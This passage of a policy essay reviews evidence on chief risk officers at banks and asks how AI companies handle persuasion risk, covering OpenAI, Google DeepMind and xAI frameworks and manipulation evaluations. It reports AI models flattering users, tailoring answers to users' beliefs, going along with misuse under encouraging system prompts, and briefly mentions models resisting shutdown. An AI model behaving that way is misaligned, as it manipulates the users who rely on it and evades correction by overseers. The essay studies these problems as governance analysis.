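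*Information conveyed in hiring announcements of senior executives* examined 120 announcements between 1992 and 2003 of executives who would oversee a company's risks as a whole, and found no significant average change in share price over two days. According to *Governance and Shareholder Response to Chief Risk Officer Appointments*, the share price was more likely to rise at companies with few outside directors. This fits the idea that a CRO is most useful where nobody else is checking the executives, but the result shows only what investors expected.

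### How researchers measure a bank's risk

Most of the studies of banks measure risk from the share price, which is public and changes every day. Volatility is how much the price typically moves, up or down, from one day to the next. Tail risk is the average loss on the worst 5% of days, or 12 to 13 of the about 250 trading days in a year. If a bank's shares fell by an average of 6% on those days, its tail risk that year was 6%.

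Two banks can have the same volatility but different tail risk. Suppose one bank's shares rise or fall by 2% every day, while another's move by 1% on most days but drop by 8% on one day in 20. Both have a volatility of about 2%, but the first bank's tail risk is 2% and the second's is 8%. Many researchers prefer to measure tail risk because banks make their money by taking risks, and a risk manager's main job is to prevent very large losses.

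### Banks with powerful risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest listed American banks, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. They argued that knowing its risks is not enough for a bank, because traders whose bonuses depend on taking risks will resist anyone who tries to stop them. They mentioned David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to warn senior managers about risky home loans before the 2007–2008 financial crisis but could not restrain them.

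The researchers built an index of how strong each bank's risk management was. Three of its five parts concern the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that oversaw risk: whether any of its outside members had worked in banking, and whether it met more often than average. The main index leaves out whether a bank had a CRO at all, because banks did not have to report this.

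Between 2000 and 2008, banks had less risk in the year after their index rose. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was followed by large falls in tail risk (0.62 standard deviations) and volatility (0.60). These results compare each bank with itself in other years, so they cannot simply reflect some banks always being more cautious.

Banks with a high index in 2006 also held fewer of the riskier mortgage investments during the crisis and had a smaller proportion of bad loans, though their stock performed only slightly better. In a later version of the study, covering 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) again found that a higher index went with lower tail risk, and also with higher profits relative to assets.

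It is less certain that strong risk management caused the lower risk. A bank with cautious leaders may both pay its CRO well and avoid dangerous investments, so the CRO might deserve little of the credit. Or banks in risky businesses may hire stronger CROs because they need them, which would make CROs look less useful than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with both problems by predicting each bank's index from figures recorded at least three years earlier, and the result held. That makes their conclusion more believable, but the method depends on those old figures having no other connection with the bank's present risk.

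The index also combines the CRO with the board committee, so it cannot show how much the CRO contributed. The average CRO probably had limited power, since the CRO was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases.

### CROs who report to the board

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied 372 American banks. Between July 2007 and December 2008, the average bank's shares lost 38% of their value. Banks with a chief risk officer among their top executives did no better than the others.

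The important factor seemed to be whom the CRO reported to, which the researchers could determine for 85 mostly larger banks. Shares of banks whose CRO reported directly to the board lost about 24 percentage points less of their value than those of comparable banks. Shares of banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive lost about 28 points more. The average bank in this group lost 26%, so these estimates imply a loss of about 2% with a CRO who reported to the board and 54% with one who reported to the chief executive.

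Differences this large are somewhat suspect. Only seven of the 85 banks had a CRO who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the figures a lot. The direction of the result stayed the same when the researchers repeated the analysis in several ways, including with profits instead of share prices, but each version still relied largely on the same 13 banks.

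Banks with a board risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met often. The estimates imply that a committee was associated with a benefit only if it met at least six or seven times a year, and the average committee met about four times.

Aebi and colleagues warn that a strong CRO may cost a bank money in good years. Some banks earned very high profits before the crisis, and a CRO who made a bank take less risk would have made it look worse than its competitors. Someone who studied only those years might have concluded that powerful CROs were a waste of money. AI companies are in a similar position now, because the industry is growing fast and a CRO who delays a release will look expensive long before anyone can tell whether the delay was worthwhile.

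### Banks that took more risk with a CRO

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, which examined the derivatives that America's 157 largest banks held between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, but were no more likely to use older and safer kinds, such as futures.

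The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that risk managers had come to see their job differently. They had gained influence during the financial troubles of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when fewer people feared a disaster. To show that they were still useful, they began to promise higher "risk-adjusted returns", meaning more profit for the amount of risk taken. When new regulations in the early 2000s led banks to promote their risk experts to top management, the people promoted already saw their job as raising these returns.

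Suppose a bank has decided it can afford to lose $100 million on an investment and currently stands to lose at most $60 million. A cautious risk manager would see the remaining $40 million as a safety margin, while someone who wants to maximise risk-adjusted returns might see it as unused capacity and recommend investing more. According to the American Sociological Association, chief risk officers saw derivatives as a way to raise risk to the limit the rules allowed.

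The other explanation is that the managers of the trading desks did less to police their own risk-taking once somebody else was officially watching the bank's risks. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for people's tendency to feel freer to do something bad after doing something good. Pernell and colleagues think appointing a CRO can have this effect on a whole organisation.

Both explanations are plausible, but a simpler one could also account for the pattern. A bank that planned to trade more complex derivatives might appoint a CRO to manage them, in which case the CRO would not have caused the extra risk. Derivative holdings are also an imperfect measure of risk, since banks can use derivatives to protect themselves against losses.

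Pernell also points out that many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis but got into far less trouble. She wonders whether Canadian CROs had different aims, or whether chief executives and large investors there controlled them better.

Either mechanism could appear at an AI company. Suppose a company lets a model agree with users' factual mistakes in at most 5% of test conversations, and a new version does so in 2%. A CRO who wanted to help the business might tell the product team that it could make the model much more agreeable. Engineers might also stop checking for flattery if they expected the CRO's staff to catch it.

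### When the law required a CRO

Banks choose whether to have a CRO and how much power to give them, and all these studies have to account for that. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 in response to the crisis, removed part of that choice. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board, and later rules required those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses the law to test the effects of both requirements on 94 banks between 2005 and 2015.

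Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in two groups. Suppose that the average risk of banks that had to appoint a CRO falls from 30 to 20 on some scale, while the risk of similar banks that already had one falls from 28 to 20. The end of the crisis and the law's many other rules affected both groups, so the second group's fall of 8 points is an estimate of how far the first group's risk would have fallen without the new CROs. The remaining 2 points of the first group's fall are the estimated effect of appointing them.

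In the real data, risk fell in both groups, but it fell more at the banks that already had a CRO. On this calculation, forcing a bank to appoint a CRO increased its volatility by 23% of the typical bank's volatility, and also increased its tail risk. The estimated chance that a bank would default and its trading in derivatives did not change significantly.

This is weak evidence that CROs make banks riskier. Only four banks had to appoint a CRO, and the researchers compared them with 19 that already had one. The comparison also works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which is doubtful because the crisis had done more damage to the banks that already had CROs.

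Suppose both groups in the invented example have a normal risk of 20, but the crisis pushed the second group up to 36 instead of 28. When the crisis ends, that group falls by 16 points and the first group by only 10. The calculation would then show a 6-point increase in risk from the new CROs, even if they did nothing. The increase in the study was no longer significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, so something like this may have happened there.

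They also used regression discontinuity, which compares banks just below a legal threshold with banks just above it. A bank with $11 billion of assets is much like one with $9 billion, except that only the larger one has to obey the rule. Suppose average risk falls steadily with size, from 24 at banks with $8 billion to 23 at banks with $9 billion. If it is 21 at $11 billion and 20 at $12 billion, the trend has continued and the rule has made no difference. If it is 18 and 17 at those two sizes, risk is 3 points lower than the trend would predict, and the rule is the most likely reason.

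The researchers found no such drop at the $10 billion threshold for risk committees. They could not run the same test for CROs because only three usable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold.

The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), concludes that there is no evidence that either requirement affected risk. That seems fair, but the result is firmer for committees than for CROs, because with four banks the study could have missed the effect of even a fairly useful CRO.

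The study also provides little evidence about CROs with real power. The researchers counted any executive with "risk" in their title as a CRO, since they could not tell from public documents whether the person had the right experience or reported to the right people. A bank whose CRO had no influence would therefore still have counted as having one. The word "risk" appeared almost twice as often in banks' filings in 2015 as in 2005, though the requirements do not seem to have caused the increase.

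Another possibility, raised in a summary of the research by Drexel University's LeBow College of Business (2023), is that the banks that stood to benefit from a CRO already had one. In that case, the law mainly affected the banks that a CRO would help least.

### Committees that banks set up by choice

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* studies the committees that CROs often report to, rather than CROs themselves. It compares banks that chose to have a risk committee with banks that the Dodd-Frank Act required to have one. Banks that set up a committee because of the Act were no less risky afterwards. Banks that had set one up earlier had lower tail risk, although their shares became more volatile overall.

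Among banks that had set up a committee by choice, those with more members experienced in risk or finance had fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk they took. Bad loans as a share of assets were about 0.25 percentage points lower when half the members had such experience than when none did. That is a considerable difference, because bad loans averaged only about 0.5% of assets at banks with a committee in 2006.

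The proposed explanation is that only large, complicated banks benefit from a separate risk committee. A small bank that lends to local businesses can track its risks through its ordinary accounts, which the board's audit committee already checks. Requiring a risk committee there adds meetings but gives the directors little new information.

This explanation is reasonable, but the banks that acted early may have differed from the others in many ways, and some may already have been getting safer. In 2006, 24 of 61 large banks had a risk committee, but these banks did not have lower risk or better returns during the crisis than the rest.

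The study includes 2017 interviews with the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees. The chairs dealt mainly with the CRO, often without the chief executive, and stressed that a good relationship meant hearing about problems early. They also said that regulatory matters took up more than half of their meeting time. In the wider group of 19 financial companies interviewed, chairs rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at 1.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5.

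The researchers conclude that the committees do more than approve whatever management proposes. But the chairs were describing their own work, and disagreement may have been rare either because the banks were well run or because the committees were too polite.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer (CRO) for much of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023. Banking Dive, a trade news site, reports that the bank had $212 billion of assets and that rising interest rates had hurt its investments. A high proportion of its deposits were uninsured, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. James Lam, who held the first CRO post in the 1990s, called the collapse a reminder of the consequences of not managing risk continuously.

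The empty post may have contributed to the bank's collapse, since a CRO might have pressed the bank to sell some investments or insure itself against higher interest rates while there was still time. But rising rates hurt mainly investments that a bank already owns, so at least some of the decisions that ruined it may have come before the vacancy. A bank that can manage without a CRO for months may also have paid little attention to the last one, in which case the vacancy and the collapse both resulted from the same neglect.

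Even if a vacant post is only a symptom, it is a useful one, because outsiders can see a vacancy much more easily than a chief risk officer's lack of influence.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies compared different things, which explains much of the disagreement.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Companies that appointed a CRO | Risk to the company | Lower |
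| Ellul and Yerramilli | Stronger and weaker risk management | Volatility and tail risk | Lower where it was stronger |
| Aebi and colleagues | CROs' rank and whom they reported to | Share returns in the crisis | Better if they reported to the board; rank made no difference |
| Pernell and colleagues | Banks with and without a CRO | Holdings of risky derivatives | Higher with a CRO |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Banks forced to appoint a CRO and banks that already had one | Mainly volatility and tail risk | No reduction, possibly an increase |
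| *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* | Committees set up by choice and by law | Tail risk, volatility and bad loans | Lower tail risk only where the bank had a choice |

Studies of banks that measured the CRO's power or access to the board mostly found benefits, while those that only recorded whether a bank had a CRO did not. This is probably the most important difference between the studies. A bank can easily give someone the title, but a CRO who is among the best-paid executives or can go straight to the board is harder to ignore. Rank alone may not be enough, since having the CRO among the top executives made no difference in the crisis.

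Selection can bias the results in either direction. CROs look more effective than they are if cautious banks tend to give them more power, and they look harmful if banks hire them when about to take more risk. The Dodd-Frank study largely avoids this problem, but it relies on four banks that had no CRO until the law required one.

The choice of tail risk measure matters too. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) calculated tail risk from a bank's returns on the stock market's worst days, whereas Balasubramanyan and colleagues used the bank's own worst days. If a scandal made a bank's shares crash on an otherwise quiet day, only the second method would count the crash. A scandal about a manipulative chatbot would probably be this kind of event.

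None of this quite explains why Li and colleagues found that CRO appointments in general lowered risk. One possible reason is that their sample included companies other than banks. Most companies want to avoid the things a CRO tries to prevent, such as a factory fire or a failed supplier, so they welcome a warning if the remedy is cheap. But banks earn money by taking the risks their CROs are supposed to limit, so other executives have a reason to resist the CRO, and the CRO has a reason to join them.

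Manipulative persuasion is more like the risks at banks, because a flattering chatbot can bring users back more often, just as a risky loan can pay more interest. If this comparison holds, the mixed results from banks are a better guide for AI companies than the more encouraging result from companies in general.

### What does not carry over to persuasion

A bank's CRO can draw on decades of records of loan defaults. If 2% of a certain kind of loan has defaulted in the past, the CRO can estimate the loss on the next thousand and will find out within a few years whether the estimate was right. AI companies have no such records for persuasion, because they can rarely tell which users a chatbot has harmed.

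Capital rules also require banks to fund more of their business with their owners' money when they take more risk. This gives risk a monetary cost that a CRO can point to when arguing with colleagues who care mainly about profit. AI companies face no similar requirement when they release a more manipulative model.

Supervisors strengthen a bank CRO's position further, because they inspect the bank regularly and talk to its directors. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, studied 91 American banks between 2015 and early 2020 and found that risk rose at the large banks whose rules Congress loosened in 2018. The change relaxed several kinds of regulation at once, so the study cannot show which one had been restraining the banks. But it suggests that part of the apparent effect of good internal management may depend on outside pressure.

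The biggest difference is that share prices measure losses to a company's owners, while most of the harm from persuasion falls on users. Suppose a more flattering chatbot would earn a company an extra $50 million, cost its users $500 million through bad decisions, and lead to $10 million in legal settlements. A CRO whose job is to protect the company could approve it, because the company would still be $40 million better off. This CRO might even look successful in a study based on share prices.

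Protecting the company can also conflict with protecting users. Like a candid datasheet, a test that shows a model is manipulative could become evidence in a lawsuit, so the company might be safer not running it. A CRO who advised against the test would reduce the company's legal risk but make the harm harder to discover.

Ellul and Yerramilli note a similar problem in banking, where creditors have less reason to limit a bank's risk-taking when the government insures its deposits or seems likely to rescue it. The public then bears some of the cost if the bank fails, and the bank's share price doesn't reflect that cost.

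A company has more reason to protect its users when it has to pay for harming them. The lawsuits that several American states have brought over ChatGPT could create that incentive if they succeed, and a CRO could then argue against a manipulative model on purely financial grounds. Public scandals can have the same effect, but only when a change in the model's behavior is as obvious as Grok's antisemitic posts or GPT-4o's flattery. Otherwise, a CRO will reduce harm to users only if the board makes that part of the job.

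There are too few leading AI developers for a useful comparison between companies, but researchers could test within one company whether a chief risk officer (CRO) reduces the risks from persuasive models. For example, the company could randomly choose which smaller model updates the CRO's team reviews before release, and have outsiders measure how often each updated model agrees with users who are wrong. A few dozen updates might show whether the reviews make a difference, provided the engineers did not know in advance which updates the team would review.

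## Whether AI companies treat persuasion as a risk to be managed

A chief risk officer can hold colleagues only to limits the company has set. Developers publish many of these limits in frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they test their most capable models and decide whether to train or release them. OpenAI's framework covered persuasion from 2023 until April 2025, when the company removed it. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework five months later, and the EU now expects companies to assess this risk. The rules remain vague, though, and OpenAI and Google restricted new models in 2026 because of hacking risks rather than persuasion.

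### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI used it to rate models from low to critical on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. A model rated critical for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised not to release a model that rated above medium on any of the four risks with its safeguards in place, so persuasion alone could in principle have blocked a release.

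The version of 15 April 2025 no longer includes persuasion. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way for the model to lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
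- Net new: nobody could have caused it on the same scale, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot leads 100,000 more people a year to stop taking a medicine. If 3% of them died or became gravely ill, that would be 3,000 people, enough to count as severe. The harm would also be new, since no propagandist in 2021 could hold a private conversation with each of 100 million people. But it would build up over months, and OpenAI could stop it by changing the model, so it would probably fail the last criterion. That criterion tends to exclude slow harms, however large, even though companies are most likely to miss them.

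Among its other reasons, the company said that many of the problems need solutions across society, and it mentioned its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a piece of content came from. Such records help people who come across a fake photograph but do little for someone talking to ChatGPT, who already knows that a machine is writing. OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.

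The 2025 framework also lists risks that do not meet its criteria but deserve more research. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to this second list and left persuasion off both. Leaving persuasion off the second list is harder to defend than the original removal. If persuasion is difficult to measure or its path to severe harm is unclear, a list for risks that need better measurement seems the obvious place for it.

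Some critics objected at once. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. An unnamed safety researcher told the magazine it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. This matters because further training can make a model much more persuasive.

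Ten days after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework, it finished releasing the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The old framework might not have prevented this, because it dealt with how persuasive a model could be when asked to persuade, and GPT-4o flattered users without being asked.

### How manipulation came back through the EU Code

The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. METR (2025) used the same four in an example framework based mainly on the Code.

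The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Even a campaign that used only true facts could qualify if it was large and covert enough. But the word "strategic" suggests a plan, so the definition is a poor fit for a model that drifts into flattery because users reward it.

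OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes the duty to assess manipulation, and Meta refused to sign.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under the Code and California's SB 53. The framework lists harmful manipulation among its four main risks and defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. Unlike the Code's definition, OpenAI's does not mention beliefs. Its examples are all organised campaigns by outsiders who misuse the model, so it does not obviously cover OpenAI's changes to its own products.

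OpenAI describes three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It estimates the severity and probability of the others, and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It believes monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The Code asks signatories to set measurable levels for all four risks, so OpenAI's approach seems to fall short. The company might reply that a made-up threshold would be worse than having none.

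Monitoring works well for detecting influence operations, which leave traces such as groups of accounts that post similar messages. Unintended persuasion is harder to detect this way because each user has an ordinary account and nobody is breaking a rule.

OpenAI now has two frameworks, and the one that omits persuasion carries more weight in its decisions. This is the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still pointed readers to the April 2025 version on 1 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company is rewriting the framework. It is doing so because a new model had come close to the critical level for cyberattacks, so there is little reason to expect the new version to bring persuasion back.

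### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite course by introducing a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model's abilities could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. Under the current wording in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and if this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale.

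In defining this level, Google DeepMind does not specify how many points of opinion change are substantial, which contexts it has identified, or how many people would have to suffer. A company could therefore argue about almost every part of the definition. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

Before a model reaches the critical level, it may cross an alert threshold, which prompts Google to assess how close it is and plan a response. A model at the critical level needs safeguards and a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before Google releases the model publicly. That body may consider whether competitors already offer an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release would add little risk. If every developer reasoned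 this way, each could cite the others' models to justify releasing its own.

Google DeepMind also has a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe, but it applies this level only to biological and other weapons, not to manipulation. A chatbot that made millions of people slightly more dependent on its approval would therefore not trigger anything unless the company judged the total harm to be severe. The framework also treats manipulation as misuse by "threat actors", so it too does not clearly cover a model that manipulates because of how Google trained it.

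Google DeepMind expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself to some extent. It concluded only that models at this level of capability do not need the most expensive protection against theft. OpenAI also looked to society for solutions, but it removed persuasion as a risk category altogether.

### The other developers

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the risks that xAI assesses under its own framework. The company's concern is that a model with superhuman ability to manipulate beliefs could produce disinformation on a large scale or damage a society's ability to tell what is true.

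The frameworks that Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft published in 2025 had no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic's thresholds concerned weapons and the automation of AI research. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Microsoft's covered the same risks as Meta's, as well as models that act autonomously. Anthropic and Microsoft must still assess their most capable models for manipulation because they signed the Code.

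| Document | Does it include manipulation? | Level at which the company must act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No | None |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, as "exploratory" | None |
| Google DeepMind's framework, April 2026 | Yes, as "exploratory" | Systematic and substantial changes to beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm |
| xAI's card for Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Yes | None given |
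| Frameworks of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | No | None |

### What the companies test

Asked what Google was doing about manipulation, a representative told a reporter that the company had developed new tests that include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later published the method. Researchers measure participants' attitudes and randomly assign each person to one of three groups. One group gets material without AI, and the other two talk to a model that the researchers have steered, either explicitly or less directly. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again and give participants a chance to act on them.

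One study measured efficacy, which is whether the model changes people, separately from propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques. Propensity did not reliably predict efficacy, and results differed between countries. A company could therefore misjudge the danger if it only counted manipulative sentences in a model's answers or tested the model only on Americans.

Google DeepMind included manipulation in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. It concluded that the model had not reached any of the framework's critical levels, so manipulation did not delay the release.

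Google did restrict a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, at first giving it only to trusted cybersecurity partners because of its hacking abilities (The Indian Express, *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*). In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google's safety report compared Argon sometimes with one older model and sometimes with another, so that it always came out ahead. He said the clearest case was sycophancy.

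xAI's manipulation test is much simpler and involves no people. In MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI devised, one model has to get another to say a secret word without using the word itself. If the word is "umbrella", for example, it might start a conversation about walking in the rain. It loses if the other model guesses the word or has not said it after 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small older model, Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI reasoned that a model that does badly at such an easy game does not pose significant risks through advanced persuasion.

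This is weak evidence, because a model could be poor at steering a small model towards a word but good at convincing a person that a vaccine is dangerous. When Chen and colleagues tested Grok on people, it changed more minds than a campaign video. xAI also did not say what score would have counted as dangerous, so a reader can't tell what result would have delayed the release.

xAI reports more useful results in the same document, under loss of control. It made two versions of each of a set of real conversations, in which the user expressed opposite beliefs, such as that aliens do or do not exist. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35% of pairs, or 38% when several copies of the model worked together, compared with 36% for Grok 4. On another test, in which users suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, the share of changed answers fell from 7% to 4%. Grok 4.20 also endorsed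 users' delusions less often than its predecessors did. So xAI had made progress on plain errors, but hardly any on stopping Grok from fitting its answers to what the user already believes.

The card also warns that Grok 4.20 went along with misuse in 32% of tests when the system prompt encouraged it, twice the rate for Grok 4, because it follows system prompts better. Given the political edits to Grok's prompt in 2025, this increase makes it more important to control who can change the prompt.

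OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about Astra's safety, which include hacking, resistance to misuse and whether the company can monitor the model's reasoning. None of the seven is about persuading users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than the previous model on tests of emotional reliance with users under 18. OpenAI says its models should not encourage dependency in users of any age. The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the scores do not measure how often Astra encourages dependency in everyday use.

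### Rules for users and rules for the company

OpenAI says it now handles persuasion partly by banning political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and by investigating misuse. These rules limit what customers may do. OpenAI could close the account of a campaign that used ChatGPT to write to voters, but the rules don't stop OpenAI from building a model better at changing voters' minds.

The bans have some effect. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had closed a group of accounts linked to China that used ChatGPT to stir up opposition to American data centres and tariffs. The operation had achieved almost nothing, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*. This supports the view that companies can deal with organised misuse after release. But OpenAI can report only the operations it finds, and the most persuasive ones may also be the hardest to find.

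The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, comes closer to limiting the company, because its staff have to train models to follow it. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including human agency, which means that models should help users make their own decisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admitted its models do not yet fully reflect the new version. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered the new version similar in practice to the old one.

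A written principle has little effect unless someone tests whether models follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 already included a rule against sycophancy, but the company did not test for it before releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o two months later. A threshold in a safety framework is stronger because it comes with a test and a decision about release. But these thresholds concern catastrophic risks, so they would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery.

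### A duty of loyalty to users

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) offers a way to cover such cases without requiring proof of a catastrophe. A fiduciary must act in another person's interests because that person depends on their judgement, as a trustee must for the beneficiary of a trust. Lange argues that the developer of an AI assistant can be a fiduciary. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, and users cannot check whose interests it serves, yet they come to rely on it over months of use. By designing an assistant that presents itself as caring and attentive, the developer in effect promises to act for the user.

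Four duties follow:

- Loyalty: the developer must not put its own interests ahead of the user's.
- Care: it must look for harm that users cannot see for themselves, such as a slow drift into delusion.
- Candour: it must tell users about important changes, preferably in advance.
- Good faith: it must change the assistant only for purposes consistent with what users reasonably expect from it.

A breach of loyalty does not require harm. A trustee who invests the fund's money in a business they profit from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made with a conflict of interest. Applying this standard to AI companies would remove one of the main obstacles to holding anyone accountable for persuasion. An investigator would not have to prove that a chatbot changed a user's mind for the worse, only that the company let its interest in keeping users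 shape the chatbot to their disadvantage.

Lange distinguishes three kinds of measurement. Training a model on signals that track real benefit to users creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is mainly a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the company knowingly leaves the fault uncorrected to keep people engaged. Measures of return visits or revenue create a true conflict. On this view, adding thumbs-up data to GPT-4o's training was at first a mistake about evidence, but releasing the update because users came back more often, as The New York Times reported the company did, would be disloyal.

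To protect decisions from this conflict, Lange proposes that companies separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design how the assistant treats users, including its training and evaluation. Independent reviewers should check the training and evaluation against users' interests. Companies should also keep an audit trail that records the grounds for each decision affecting users, and make it possible to identify who was responsible. The audit trail would fill one of the main gaps in datasheets.

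These measures only insulate the decision from the conflict. Fiduciary law requires a company to eliminate a conflict if possible, neutralise it if not, and stop the activity if it can do neither. Lange accepts that neutralising will be hard. Training can shape a chatbot's answers to retain users, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice. If engineers cannot remove that influence from the answers, the company would have to stop training on engagement.

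A company could also comply with the proposal only formally. Two separate teams would still answer to the same chief executive, who decides which results earn a promotion. If the design team knows that its budget depends on growth, separating the teams moves the conflict without removing it. Independent review would help more, provided the reviewers have no commercial tie to the company and can publish their findings, as Lange recommends for monitoring slow harms.

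Lange acknowledges that the proposal has limits. It applies to assistants that people use over long periods, but not necessarily to open models that they run on their own computers. Legal scholars have criticised earlier plans to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, partly because a company whose business depends on attention may be unable to be loyal to its users, and partly because the label could replace stronger regulation. Lange's argument is moral, and does not show that separating teams makes chatbots less manipulative.

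### Severe risk or product policy

OpenAI has a reasonable case for leaving persuasion to its product rules. It reserves its framework for the worst dangers so that they get enough attention, and adding every social harm would dilute that attention. Most persuasion is harmless or useful, and an average shift in opinion doesn't show whether people changed their minds for good reasons. The effects of single conversations mostly fade within months. Companies can also change a model after release, unlike a biological weapon, which nobody can recall.

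The case for treating persuasion as a severe risk rests mainly on scale and on how hard the harm is to see. Models have out-persuaded champion debaters, users rarely notice false claims, and a small effect can matter when it reaches hundreds of millions of people. In a close election, for example, if a chatbot with 50 million voters among its users moved 0.2% of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 200,000 votes. Nobody could rerun the election afterwards, so a remedy that depends on noticing the problem first would come too late.

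Google DeepMind's experiments can show whether a new model is markedly more manipulative than the last one, although they need many participants and cannot reproduce years of use. They therefore also weaken the argument that testing before release is unsuitable and that companies should rely on monitoring instead.

The strongest objection to the thresholds is that they start too high. The harm from persuasion can grow gradually with each update. Waiting for severe harm makes sense for weapons because a model below that threshold may do almost no harm. A company could keep its severe category for election interference and similar campaigns, and also let a product executive or risk officer stop any release that fails a lower limit, such as a rise in how often the model agrees with users' mistakes. OpenAI took a step towards this after the GPT-4o update by promising to let behavioural problems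 block a release, but without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell when it has broken that promise.

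## Who checks that the measures are carried out

A company can publish a limit on flattery, appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) and still release whatever model it likes. It can also safetywash, or exaggerate its commitment to safety, without lying. For example, it could truthfully announce that it tests every model for manipulation and that a senior executive reviews the results, even if the test has 50 easy questions and the executive has never delayed a release.

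Checking that the measures are carried out means looking at the tests, their results and the decisions that followed. The company's own auditors, outside auditors, regulators and independent researchers could each do some of this. Those closer to the company can usually see more, but they are less free to tell the public what they find.

### Internal audit

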